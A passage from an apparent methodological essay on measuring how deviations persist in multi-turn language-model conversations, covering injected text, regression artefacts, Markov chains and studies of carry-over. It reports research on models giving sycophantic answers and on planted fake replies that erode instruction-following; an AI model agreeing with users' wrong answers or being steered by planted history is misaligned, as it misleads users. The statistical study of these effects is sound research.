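The gap between the two memory rules also appears too early for the memory limit to explain it. The context reaches 12,000 characters only around step 19 or 20, so the two versions of the loop should behave the same at step 15. Yet 34.5% of runs jumped in one and 68% in the other. Among the runs that jumped, similar shares were still outside the starting cluster at the end, 81% with limited memory and 78% with full history. The 14 replies after the injection, at about 600 characters each, add only 8,400 characters,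 so a 400-token injection (about 1,600 characters) should still be in the context at the last step.

A more likely reason for the gap is that the clusters were fitted separately for each experiment. The choice of clusters can greatly change the results. Kaplanski extended the full-history runs by 50 steps and refitted the clusters to include the new text. For runs with a 1,500-token injection, the share counted as still in the new basin at the original last step then fell from 51% to 19%, even though the text up to that step was unchanged. The memory rule may still matter, but a fair test would sort both sets of runs into one set of clusters.

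The jump immediately after the largest injections means little, because a 1,500-token injection is about 6,000 characters long, so the 4,000 characters being scored are all injected text. The last step is more informative, because by then the scored text is the model's own. But an undisturbed run might also have changed cluster between step 14 and the last step, and the "left for good" figure doesn't subtract such changes.

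This timing problem produced an odd dip in the share that stayed in the new basin, which fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. About half of the dip disappeared when Kaplanski let the model write for three more steps before recording which new cluster it was in. The dip also shrank from 14 points to 4 when the runs continued to step 79 under the original clusters. Experimenters should therefore let the model write a few replies before deciding where an injection has sent it.

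### When switching is true by definition

In two other loops, each output replaces the whole context. One loop paraphrases the text at each step, and the other summarises and negates it. Kaplanski at first replaced the model's output at step 15 with the injected text. That text was then the model's entire context at step 16, so the injection itself changed the loop's position, whatever the model did.

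The control for this is an insert-only injection. The model sees the foreign text once, while writing its reply at step 15, and only the reply goes into the next context. Each cell of the table gives the share of 50 runs that ended elsewhere.

| Loop | Text kept, 80 tokens | Text kept, 200 tokens | Text shown once, 80 tokens | Text shown once, 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue, appending | 54% | 70% | 40% | 36% |
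| Paraphrase, replacing | 92% | 98% | 32% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replacing | 90% | 92% | 18% | 12% |

The replacing loops appeared fragile mostly because of the overwriting. The appending loop's figures of 40% and 36% are close to the 35% from chance divergence in the main experiment, so there is little sign that seeing the text once had a lasting effect.

Kaplanski attributes the remaining differences between loops to how well each one carries a trace of the injection forward. That may be right, but the loops could also differ in how much their runs diverge by chance. The reported control rate of 0% doesn't rule this out, because it seems to come from comparing each control with itself.

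### How far the results carry

All the dose curves come from GPT-4o mini. A rerun on GPT-4.1 nano, also an OpenAI model, reproduced the broad differences between loops but didn't test the 40-token figure, the chance divergence or the memory result.

The outcomes also depend on how the text is embedded and sorted. At 400 tokens with limited memory, the share that stayed in the new basin was 10%, 16% or 40% under three ways of clustering, and 27% when only the latest reply was scored. Judging by another model's descriptions, the main loop's clusters differ mostly in style, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial. "Ended elsewhere" may thus mean that a story turned into a tutorial, which doesn't show whether the text became false or harmful. The consequences of planted wrong answers and faulty tool results, which later sections cover, are easier to judge.

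Results also differed by starting text. In an early trial, 10%, 40%, 90% and 50% of philosophical texts ended elsewhere at 20, 80, 200 and 400 tokens, respectively. For emotional texts, the shares were 30%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but a single threshold of 40 tokens may obscure quite different responses.

### Lyapunov exponents

Some researchers describe the separation of two runs as a rate, borrowed from the study of chaos. If d(0) is the distance between the runs just after the disturbance and d(t) is the distance t turns later, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

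λ(t) = (1/t) × ln(d(t)/d(0))

A distance that grows from 0.01 to 0.08 in three turns gives λ = ln(8)/3 = 0.69, so it doubled each turn on average. Under the toy rule, with the noise cancelled, λ is ln|φ|, so a growth factor of 0.5 gives −0.69 and one of 1.2 gives 0.18. The distance grows when λ is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

In mathematics, the true exponent is the limit of this formula as the disturbance becomes infinitely small and the time infinitely long. Neither limit makes sense for text. The smallest change is one token, and if two runs have written identical replies, d(0) is zero and the formula is undefined. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, acknowledge the first problem and propose a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" calculated from embeddings. But they measure how a disturbance changes from layer to layer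 inside one model, so their results don't show what happens from turn to turn.

Distances between texts also stop growing once the texts are about as different as they can get. If a distance starts at 0.001, reaches 0.7 by turn 2 and stays there, the exponent falls from 3.3 at turn 2 to 0.33 at turn 20 and 0.07 at turn 100. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves only to the period before the distance levelled off, but the curves still generally fitted poorly because the distance rose in jumps.

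Because of random sampling, two undisturbed runs also diverge, so they too can have a positive Lyapunov exponent. A Lyapunov exponent for text therefore needs the same control pairs as any other measure, and it is best treated as a summary of one stretch of one experiment.

### Temperature and sample size

Raising the temperature should increase chance differences between runs. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, two separate draws pick the same token 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 79% at 1 and 61% at 2. It is less clear how much this affects whole conversations.

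*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations, though not in conversations, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. In all six settings, the answers grew more varied as the temperature rose, and the five most common destinations became less stable. Kaplanski tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and measured how well a run's position at step 10 predicted its final cluster. Accuracy was 57–61% for the dialogue loop and 52–65% for the appending loop. But at the usual temperature of 0.8, accuracy for the appending loop was 52% in this small trial and 80% in the full experiment, a larger difference than any between temperatures. An experimenter should therefore measure chance divergence at the temperature the real system uses.

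Chance divergence also determines how many runs an experiment needs. Let p₁ be the share of control pairs that differ and p₂ the share of injected pairs that differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of pairs needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 35% to 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 370.

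| Control pairs that differ | Injected pairs that differ | Pairs needed per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 40% | 1,470 |
| 35% | 45% | 370 |
| 35% | 55% | 90 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |

If each conversation supplies one A, one B and one Z, 370 pairs per arm require about 1,100 runs. Copying the conversation at the injection point makes the control pairs differ less, so it takes fewer runs to detect the same 10-point rise, as the last row shows.

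By this formula, 200 pairs per arm can reliably detect a rise of about 14 points, and 50 pairs a rise of about 27. Kaplanski's net effect of 7 points at 20 tokens is therefore too small for the design to detect reliably, but the effect of 32 points at 400 tokens is easily large enough.

The formula assumes the pairs are independent, which they aren't if many share a starting text or subject. The chance divergence of 34.7% was estimated from 600 comparisons, but these count each pair twice, once in each order, and involve only 50 starting texts. Its stated 95% interval of 31% to 39% is therefore too narrow.

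Correlation within the five families could matter even more. With 40 runs per family and a correlation of just 0.05 between outcomes in the same family, 200 runs carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.05), or 68, independent runs. When Kaplanski allowed for differences between families, the 95% interval for the size at which half the runs end elsewhere was 8.5 to 242 tokens. Adding new kinds of starting text would narrow this interval, while more repeats of the same 50 texts would hardly change it.

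## Estimating the growth factor from a series of scores

An experimenter can estimate the growth factor, φ, by comparing injected and untouched runs. They randomly choose which copies of a conversation receive the injection, average the drift scores in each group at every turn, and take the difference between the two averages. If the differences are 10 at the injection and 6, 3.6 and 2.2 over the next three turns, each is about 0.6 times the one before, so φ is about 0.6 and the half-life is about 1.4 turns.

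Dividing averages is better than averaging the ratios from individual pairs, because some pairs will differ by almost nothing and dividing by a number near zero gives an enormous ratio. Later ratios are also less reliable. If each average difference has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 1, the first ratio has a standard error of about 0.12 and the third about 0.33. Fitting one curve, 10 × φ^t, to all the turns makes better use of the data.

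The ratios should also be roughly constant. Differences of 10, 6, 5.4 and 5.1 give ratios of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.94, which suggests that part of the deviation fades at once and the rest stays. A single factor of 0.8 fits the first and last values but predicts that only 11% of the deviation remains after ten turns.

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, used an estimate of this kind to study how chatbots respond to personal disclosures. In one set of conversations, a simulated user built up to an emotionally vulnerable disclosure and then returned to impersonal facts, while in the comparison set the user shared only impersonal facts. They measured persistence by a retention ratio, the difference between the two sets at a later turn divided by the difference at turn 7. Most of the initial differences in the chatbots' behaviour had shrunk but were still detectable after four turns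 of impersonal facts. If half of a difference remains after four turns and it fades at a constant rate, φ is the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. The study's ratios may be somewhat too low, because the researchers followed only differences that were statistically significant at the start, and such differences tend to be overestimates.

### A regression on undisturbed conversations

In most studies, researchers don't deliberately introduce a deviation, so they have to infer the growth factor φ from the score's ordinary fluctuations. Dongre and colleagues did this using the KL divergence between each tested model and GPT-4.1 as the score.

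In their rewriting task, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The task ran for eight turns, with new requests for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. Their other experiments used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, and the tested models played the customers. Some runs included reminders of the original goal, at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task and turns 4 and 7 in τ-bench.

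Without reminders, the τ-bench scores stayed within a fairly narrow band. With reminders, average KL fell by 6% to 12%. (Another table in the paper shows drops of 16% to 42%, on a scale more than ten times smaller, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

To find out whether high scores tended to come back down, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

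ΔD(t) = D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

They interpreted a negative b as a restoring force and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b, where the line crosses zero. Subtracting D(t) from both sides of the toy rule, D(t+1) = c + φD(t) + noise, gives the same equation with a = c and b = φ − 1, so the growth factor φ is 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders | a | b | Growth factor, 1 + b | Equilibrium, −a/b | R² |
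| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.735 | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.8 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.742 | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.6 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | 15.507 | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.8 | 0.494 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | 15.818 | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.7 | 0.278 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | 29.202 | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.4 | 0.723 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 42.927 | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.6 | 0.538 |

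All six values of b are negative. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift is bounded and controllable, and that conversations don't inevitably decay.

Deviations fade only if the growth factor, 1 + b, lies between −1 and 1, so b must be between −2 and 0, not merely negative. The value of b in the last row is outside this range. Taken literally, its growth factor would turn a deviation of 1 into −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0. The paper reports bounded scores for this model, so the value is more likely due to the very short series than to instability.

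The series seems to be very short. The paper gives a rank correlation for each fit, and all six values are multiples of 1/28 (−0.321 is −9/28, for example), as they would be for seven points without ties. Eight turns give seven changes, so each fit probably uses a single eight-turn series, perhaps an average over several conversations. If it is an average, its ups and downs may largely reflect the requests, since every conversation received the same new request at the same turn. The regression also uses the score at turn 8 only to calculate the last change, never as a starting level. The paper notes that all the models shifted at that turn, and one late jump can make the fitted line much steeper.

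### What scores without any memory look like

Suppose someone rolled a die at each turn and recorded the result as the drift score. The next roll averages 3.5 whatever the last one was, so the average change is −2.5 after a 6 and +2.5 after a 1. The regression would give ΔD = 3.5 − D, with b = −1 and an equilibrium of 3.5, although nothing pulls a die back towards its average.

The same holds for any score that varies independently around a constant. Let D(t) = m + e(t), where the e's are independent and have variance σ². Then ΔD(t) = e(t+1) − e(t), and

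- the covariance of ΔD and D is −σ², so b = −σ²/σ² = −1
- the variance of ΔD is 2σ²
- the correlation of ΔD and D is −σ²/(σ × √2σ) = −1/√2, or about −0.71
- R² is the square of that correlation, 0.5

Without reminders, GPT-4.1 has b = −0.957 and LLaMA-3.1-70B has b = −1.049, and R² is 0.494 for both. These fits can't distinguish a restoring force from no carry-over at all. It is partly luck that the values are so close to those expected with no carry-over, because seven random points can easily give quite different ones. But if the fits use seven points, all six slopes are within 1.5 standard errors of −1, based on the standard errors implied by b and R².

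A growth factor of zero would be good news, since a deviation would then vanish within one turn, but the estimate is very imprecise. For GPT-4.1 without reminders, the standard error is about 0.43, and a conventional 95% interval for the growth factor runs from about −1.1 to 1.2, a range that includes instant recovery, very slow fading and growth.

The fitted equilibria add little either, because when scores don't depend on earlier ones, −a/b just estimates their average. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift under reminders, but the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. That rise is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that reminders do harm.

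Medical researchers have argued about the same regression for years. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) give the same correlation of −1/√2 for two unrelated measurements with equal spread in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. Stroke researchers disputed a rule that most patients recover about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics pointed out that initial impairment can correlate strongly with improvement even if initial and later impairment are unrelated.

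Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, accept that zero is the wrong benchmark but argue that the rule may still be right. They prefer to check whether patients' scores are less spread out at follow-up than at the start. In several datasets, they found a relationship that the artefact couldn't explain.

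That check wouldn't help once a conversation has settled, because new noise replaces the spread that fading removes, so the spread stays constant for any φ between −1 and 1. The check could work just after an experimenter has pushed conversations apart with injections of different sizes.

For ordinary conversations, a shuffling test is more useful. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measured whether changes in word meaning persist from one time slice to the next, then shuffled the order of the slices 1,000 times to see what the measure would be without persistence. An experimenter can do the same with the turns of a conversation. If deviations carry over with a positive φ, b should be clearly less negative for the real order than for the shuffled orders. The experimenter has to remove any steady trend first, because shuffling also destroys trends,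 and a trend could therefore be mistaken for carry-over.

### The bound and the case for it

Dongre and colleagues also offer a mathematical bound on how far the score can be from its equilibrium D*:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise at any turn, and δ is the average strength of the reminders. The bound can't hold as written when δ is larger than ε. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the right-hand side is 0 after one turn and −1 after two, but a distance can't be negative. The paper uses this same case, where δ is larger than ε, to explain how strong reminders lower the equilibrium.

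Reminders that subtract δ at every turn lower the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), and the score eventually stays within about ε/(1 − λ) of the new level. However, the bound assumes that λ is below 1, which is what an experiment needs to test. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that the systematic change g(D) is monotone, but g(D) = 0.2D is also monotone and gives a growth factor of 1.2.

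The researchers call the model an interpretive lens and the bound illustrative, and they acknowledge that it may not describe all models or settings. They also repeated the fit on resampled sets of conversations (bootstrapping), and b remained negative throughout. Their best evidence for bounded drift is still the level scores themselves, although the rewriting task lasted only eight turns. The bootstrap adds less because independent noise also produces a negative b, and short series tend to produce one even when nothing fades.

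### Short series and unit-root tests

In a short series, the regression usually underestimates φ. It has to estimate the conversation's normal level from the same few turns, so if the score is unusually high throughout, the regression treats that high level as normal. Only the brief ups and downs around it are left to count as deviations. For a single series with n changes, the bias is approximately −(1 + 3φ)/n, which gives these average estimates:

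| True φ | 7 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With seven changes, a deviation with a true half-life of about three turns would therefore appear to have a half-life of about 0.6 turns. The formula is rough for such short series and when φ is close to 1, where the true bias tends to be larger.

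A better estimator helps only a little. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) compared several methods on simulated series of 10 to 100 points. All of them performed poorly at 10 points. At 25 points, most reached an 80% chance of detecting positive carry-over only when the true φ was at least 0.7, while at 100 points a φ of 0.3 was enough. Krone and colleagues recommend at least 50 points when estimating φ in a moving window, which is also a sensible minimum for a single conversation.

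A unit-root test checks whether the data can rule out φ = 1, the case where deviations never fade. The best-known version, the Dickey–Fuller test, divides b by its standard error. Because of the bias, the usual statistical tables don't apply. With 25 observations, the result must be below about −3.0 to rule out φ = 1 with a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about −1.7 in an ordinary one-sided test. Shorter series need a slightly lower value.

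If the fits by Dongre and colleagues rest on seven points, their values run from −1.4 to −3.6. Only LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders passes, at −3.6. Each of the other five could fit either deviations that never fade or deviations that vanish at once.

Failing the test isn't evidence of growth, because the test often misses slow fading. Even 100 turns are usually too few to distinguish φ = 0.95 from φ = 1. Passing doesn't quite prove stability either, since the test also rejects φ = 1 when b is below −2, where deviations switch sign each turn and grow. If the task gets steadily harder, the regression needs a trend term, or the rising baseline can look like deviations that never fade.

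### Errors in the score itself

Unreliable scores also make deviations seem to fade faster than they do. Suppose a judge model's random errors account for a share k of the variance in the scores. These errors don't carry over from one turn to the next, so the regression gives a growth factor of φ(1 − k), even in a long series. If φ is 0.9 and k is 0.5, the measured factor is 0.45, and the half-life appears to be 0.9 turns instead of 6.6.

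If k is known, the experimenter can undo the damage with a correction that Chiolero and colleagues attribute to Blomqvist:

corrected b = (measured b + k)/(1 − k)

In the example, the measured b is −0.55, and the correction gives (−0.55 + 0.5)/0.5 = −0.1, so φ = 0.9 again. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated data about children's body mass index. It recovered the right answer when they supplied the correct error variance, but not when the variance was too high or too low. Having a judge model rate the same replies several times gives an estimate of k.

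Scores more than one turn apart provide another check. In the example, the correlation between scores is 0.45 one turn apart, 0.41 two turns apart and 0.36 three turns apart. Without measurement error, a true φ of 0.45 would give correlations of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09. The rate at which the correlations fall can therefore be used to estimate φ, even when measurement error has lowered all of them.

The two approaches can disagree on real data. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) estimated how long the similarity of posts in an agent community stays correlated with its earlier values. The correlation between neighbouring measurements implied a decay time (the time for the correlation to fall to 37%) of 10.8 hours, while a curve fitted to the decline in correlation gave 17.1 hours. Either measurement error or a mixture of fast and slow changes would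 make the first estimate shorter than the second.

The scores reported by Dongre and colleagues may also contain measurement error. GPT-4.1 compared with itself should score close to zero, and they report that its self-divergence stayed below 0.05. Yet their fit for GPT-4.1 without reminders has an equilibrium of 1.8 and residuals with a standard deviation of 2.7, so something other than drift was apparently changing the score.

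Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, ran a similar regression on human writing, using keystroke logs from more than 4,000 essays. He measured how far each draft was from the pattern of word similarities typical of finished essays, and tested whether drafts that were far away then moved closer. The slope was −0.81. Overestimating the starting distance makes the next change look more negative, so he estimated the error that successive drafts share and subtracted its effect. The slope stayed at −0.81, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.68.

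That suggests a real tendency to return, with a growth factor of about 0.19 between measurements. But the correction worked only after he dropped one term from the model, and it covers only the kind of error he modelled. He also warns that regression to the mean could still inflate the result.

### Pooling conversations with different averages

An obvious remedy for short series is to combine many conversations, but this can introduce the opposite error. Suppose one support bot always scores around 2 and another around 10, and neither carries anything over from turn to turn. A high score still predicts a high score at the next turn, simply because it probably came from the second bot. If v is the variance within conversations and u the variance between their averages, a regression that ignores the difference finds

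measured φ = (φv + u)/(v + u)

With φ = 0.2 and u three times as large as v, the measured factor is 0.8, so a deviation that is almost gone after two turns appears to have a half-life of about three turns.

Subtracting each conversation's own average removes this error but brings back the short-series bias. In *To center or not to center?*, Hamaker and Grasman (2015) simulated the equivalent problem for people's daily moods, with a true φ of 0.3 and 20 measurements per person. After they subtracted each person's average, the estimate was about 0.23. Adding people narrowed the 95% intervals around the wrong value without correcting it, so the intervals contained the true value in 76% of simulations with 20 people but only 20% with 100 people.

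For many pooled series with n changes each, the bias is about −(1 + φ)/n. This is smaller than for a single series because pooling averages out some of the error, but the formula doesn't include the number of series. With φ = 0.3, the formula gives −0.07 for 20 measurements per series and −0.03 for 50, matching the simulations.

Hamaker and Grasman had more success with a multilevel model, which treats people's different levels as draws from a common distribution and doesn't subtract each person's average from the previous score. Its estimates were almost unbiased. However, subtracting averages worked better for finding out what makes φ larger in some people than in others. Subtracting averages might therefore be preferable for comparing growth factors between chatbots, while the multilevel model is better for estimating the average growth factor.

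### How many turns and conversations

For an injection experiment, the number of pairs depends mainly on the size of the injection. Let Δ be the initial difference between the arms and s the standard deviation of scores within an arm. If the noise is independent between arms and turns, estimating φ from the first ratio with a standard error of E takes about

pairs = 2(1 + φ²) × (s/Δ)² / E²

For φ = 0.6, this gives the following numbers.

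| Initial difference, Δ/s | Pairs for a standard error of 0.1 | Pairs for a standard error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,090 | 4,350 |
| 1 | 270 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 70 | 270 |

Doubling the injection's effect means you need only a quarter as many pairs, but a large injection may push the conversation into another basin, where φ is different.

Slower fading takes more turns to detect. At φ = 0.6, only 13% of a deviation is left after four turns, so later turns add little. At φ = 0.95, 81% is left, which is hard to distinguish from no fading. If the initial difference is one standard deviation and its size is well known, an 80% chance of detecting this fading requires about 460 pairs at turn 4 but only about 60 at turn 14, when the deviation has halved.

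Without injections, the length of each conversation matters more than the number of conversations. For example, if the true φ is 0.5 and each conversation's average is subtracted from its scores, 800 turns split into 100 conversations of eight turns give an estimate of φ with a standard error of about 0.03 and a bias of about −0.2. If the same 800 turns are split into 16 conversations of 50 turns, the standard error is the same but the bias is only −0.03.

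## Estimating persistence from yes-or-no events

A refusal, a false answer or a broken instruction either happens at a given turn or doesn't, so its drift score is 1 or 0. The probability of the event can shrink by half, even though the score can't. If the support bot jokes at turn 5, it may be much more likely than usual to joke at turn 6, slightly more likely at turn 7, and back to its usual rate by turn 10.

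### The two-state chain

In a two-state Markov chain, the chance of an event at the next turn depends only on whether the event happened at this turn. To estimate the chain, an experimenter counts how often jokes follow jokes and how often they follow turns without one. Suppose the counts for the support bot give these rates:

| This turn | Joke next turn | No joke next turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
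| Joke | 60% | 40% |
| No joke | 20% | 80% |

If a turn contains a joke, the chance of a joke on that turn and the next three is 100%, 60%, 44% and 38%. If it doesn't, the chances are 0%, 20%, 28% and 31%. The gap between the two is 100, 40, 16 and 6 percentage points, so it is multiplied by about 0.4 each turn. This factor, λ, is the difference between the two rates in the "joke next turn" column, 0.6 − 0.2.

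This is the same chain as Miranda's model of runs that go off track and return, so the share of conversations with a joke follows the toy rule. With c = 0.2 and φ = λ = 0.4, the share settles at 33%.

Papers often report the trace of the table, which is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state. Here it is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The trace always equals 1 + λ, because the chance of no joke after no joke is one minus the chance of a joke after no joke:

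trace = P(joke after joke) + 1 − P(joke after no joke) = 1 + λ

A trace of 1 means no carry-over, and a trace of 2 means that the bot never changes state.

### Carry-over in refusals, false answers and sycophancy

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) estimated such chains for three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B). It used 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each model and dataset, with greedy decoding. The user asked successive questions from the same dataset, and a program searched each reply for key phrases or the correct answer.

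Two datasets tested for false answers and two for refusals. The other two tested for sycophancy, which means giving in to the user's opinion. In one, an unsure user suggested a correct answer and a sycophantic model doubted it. In the other, a confident user gave a wrong answer and a sycophantic model agreed.

| Behaviour (dataset) | Rate after the behaviour | Rate after its absence | Trace | Half-life in turns |
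| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False answer (Natural Questions) | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 0.3 |
| False answer (TriviaQA) | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy (confident user) | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 0.4 |
| Sycophancy (unsure user) | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.2 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.3 |

The half-lives are calculated with λ as the growth factor. Even if they are accurate, they are short. At λ = 0.59, about 7% of the excess is left after five turns.

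On Natural Questions, the models gave a false answer 74% of the time after a false answer and 62% of the time after a correct one. A false answer therefore raised the rate of further false answers by only 12 points, the same as on TriviaQA. This is weaker carry-over than Simhi and colleagues see in some individual rates, such as the 74%, even where the trace is close to 1.

They also tested two closed models, leaving out refusals because the companies' own filters can block such requests.

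| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Unsure user | Confident user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

With 100 conversations, a trace for one model has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so the four values between 0.99 and 1.05 are hard to distinguish from no carry-over.

### Similar questions can look like carry-over

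The order of the questions may explain much of this. To make the conversations coherent, the researchers started with a random question and then repeatedly added the most similar remaining question. Sensitive questions therefore tend to follow one another, as do hard ones.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of its earlier replies. If the requests come in long blocks of one kind, and each kind makes up half of the total, then after a refusal there is a 90% chance that the current block is dangerous. The chance of another refusal is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After an answered request, the chance of a refusal is 18%. The trace is 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, higher than any in the study, even though the model's earlier replies have no effect on its later ones.

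Simhi and colleagues ran two further tests that help here. They shuffled the questions, and they compared Llama's replies to the same question across conversations, grouped by what Llama had done on the previous turn.

| Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
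| Confident user | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Unsure user | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude from the shuffled conversations that carry-over needs a coherent topic. That may be true, but shuffling also breaks up the clusters of sensitive questions, so the traces would fall even without any carry-over.

The last column is more informative. There, λ for refusals drops from nearly 0.6 to 0.17 and 0.05, which suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from the questions. The drop is smaller for sycophancy, and λ hardly changes when the user is confident. The largest remaining λ, 0.20, corresponds to a half-life of 0.4 turns.

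The paper's table for this test almost certainly has its two row labels swapped. It gives Llama a 74% chance of staying correct on Natural Questions and a 29% chance of staying wrong, whereas the main results average 38% and 74%. The order is the reverse of the main results on all six datasets, and swapping the labels brings most of the numbers close to those results. The traces are unaffected because each is the sum of the two probabilities.

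These traces are also imprecise. The TriviaQA percentages, 32.43 and 70.27, match 12 and 26 cases out of 37. If each row had only 37 cases, the standard error of that trace would be about 0.11. The test also includes only questions that Llama had handled both ways, which are probably the ones that earlier replies can influence most. Whether the previous reply was a refusal was not randomized, so whatever led to that refusal may also have led to the next. Random injection would remove this last problem.

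Labelling errors have the opposite effect and hide real carry-over. In a manual check of 900 replies, the automatic labels were wrong 6.5% of the time. If such errors were random, they would shrink λ by about a quarter for a behaviour that occurs in half of all replies. Human labels aren't perfect either. In *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026), two people judged whether a revised text still showed traces of an approach the user had told the model to drop, and they agreed on 85% of replies.

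The question order also matters for the paper's main claim that conversations become caught in a "geometric trap". Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between a model's average activations with and without each behaviour. For Llama, the angle was 54° and 67° on the two refusal datasets but only 11° to 13° for false answers. Across all models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). But shuffling the questions left the angles almost unchanged (Llama's 67° became 69°), while the refusal traces fell nearly to 1. A wide angle therefore isn't enough to keep a model in one state. The angle may mainly measure how clearly the model's activations separate refusing from answering.

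### Why a fitted chain always forgets

Since λ is the difference between two probabilities, it can't be above 1. It equals 1 only if the model never leaves either state. A two-state chain with fixed rates therefore can't show a growing deviation, even when fitted to conversations where each joke makes the next one more likely. The half-lives above assume fading, so they aren't evidence for it.

To look for growth, the experimenter has to consider more than one earlier turn. If the chance of a joke is 40% after one joke, 60% after two in a row and 80% after three, the habit is getting stronger. A chain based on the last three turns would still settle down eventually unless it had a state it could never leave, but it would show that longer streaks are harder to break.

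Simhi and colleagues compared the chance of a behaviour after an unbroken streak with its chance when the earliest turn of that streak lacked the behaviour. The most recent turn mattered most by far, but the second and third turns back still had a small positive effect. Clustered questions could also produce this effect. In the invented example, the chance of another refusal is 82% after one refusal and 89% after two, because two refusals are stronger evidence that the block is dangerous.

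Planting the earlier replies avoids that problem. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to answer in a particular way, then inserted between 1 and 50 replies that did something else, as if the model had written them. Models followed the instruction less often as the number of planted replies grew, which suggests that the last reply isn't the only one that matters. GPT-5.2 without reasoning fell to 50% compliance or below after one planted reply when the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, but only after 43 on tasks such as translation. Adding replies also moves the instruction further back in the conversation, so the number of replies may not be the only cause.

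Even so, a simple chain often predicts average behaviour fairly well. In Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, two copies of a model took opposite sides of a question and discussed it for ten rounds. The predicted share of pairs in agreement after t rounds is

p(t) = π(1 − λ^t)

where π is the long-run share. This curve missed the observed shares by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate and 6.3 for a chain that remembers two turns. A good fit to the average doesn't show that each conversation follows the chain, however, since many different mixtures of conversations produce a curve that rises and levels off.

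That matters when someone uses the chain to predict beyond the data. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice maths questions and then sent the same challenge nine times. When the challenge was "Think again", the chain's predicted accuracy at the final turn was within 0.4 points of the measured accuracy for GPT-4.1 nano and within 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With "Are you sure?", the chain predicted that Gemini's accuracy would eventually fall from 41% to 26%, but the lowest it reached in ten turns was 36%. The 26% prediction depends on the assumption that every answer is equally easy to overturn. If some of Gemini's answers were guesses and others were firm, its accuracy could level off much sooner.

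### Time to the first failure

For some events, such as leaking a password, the first occurrence is what matters. Survival analysis deals with the time until that point. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing at a turn among conversations that haven't failed yet. The share that survive to turn t is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

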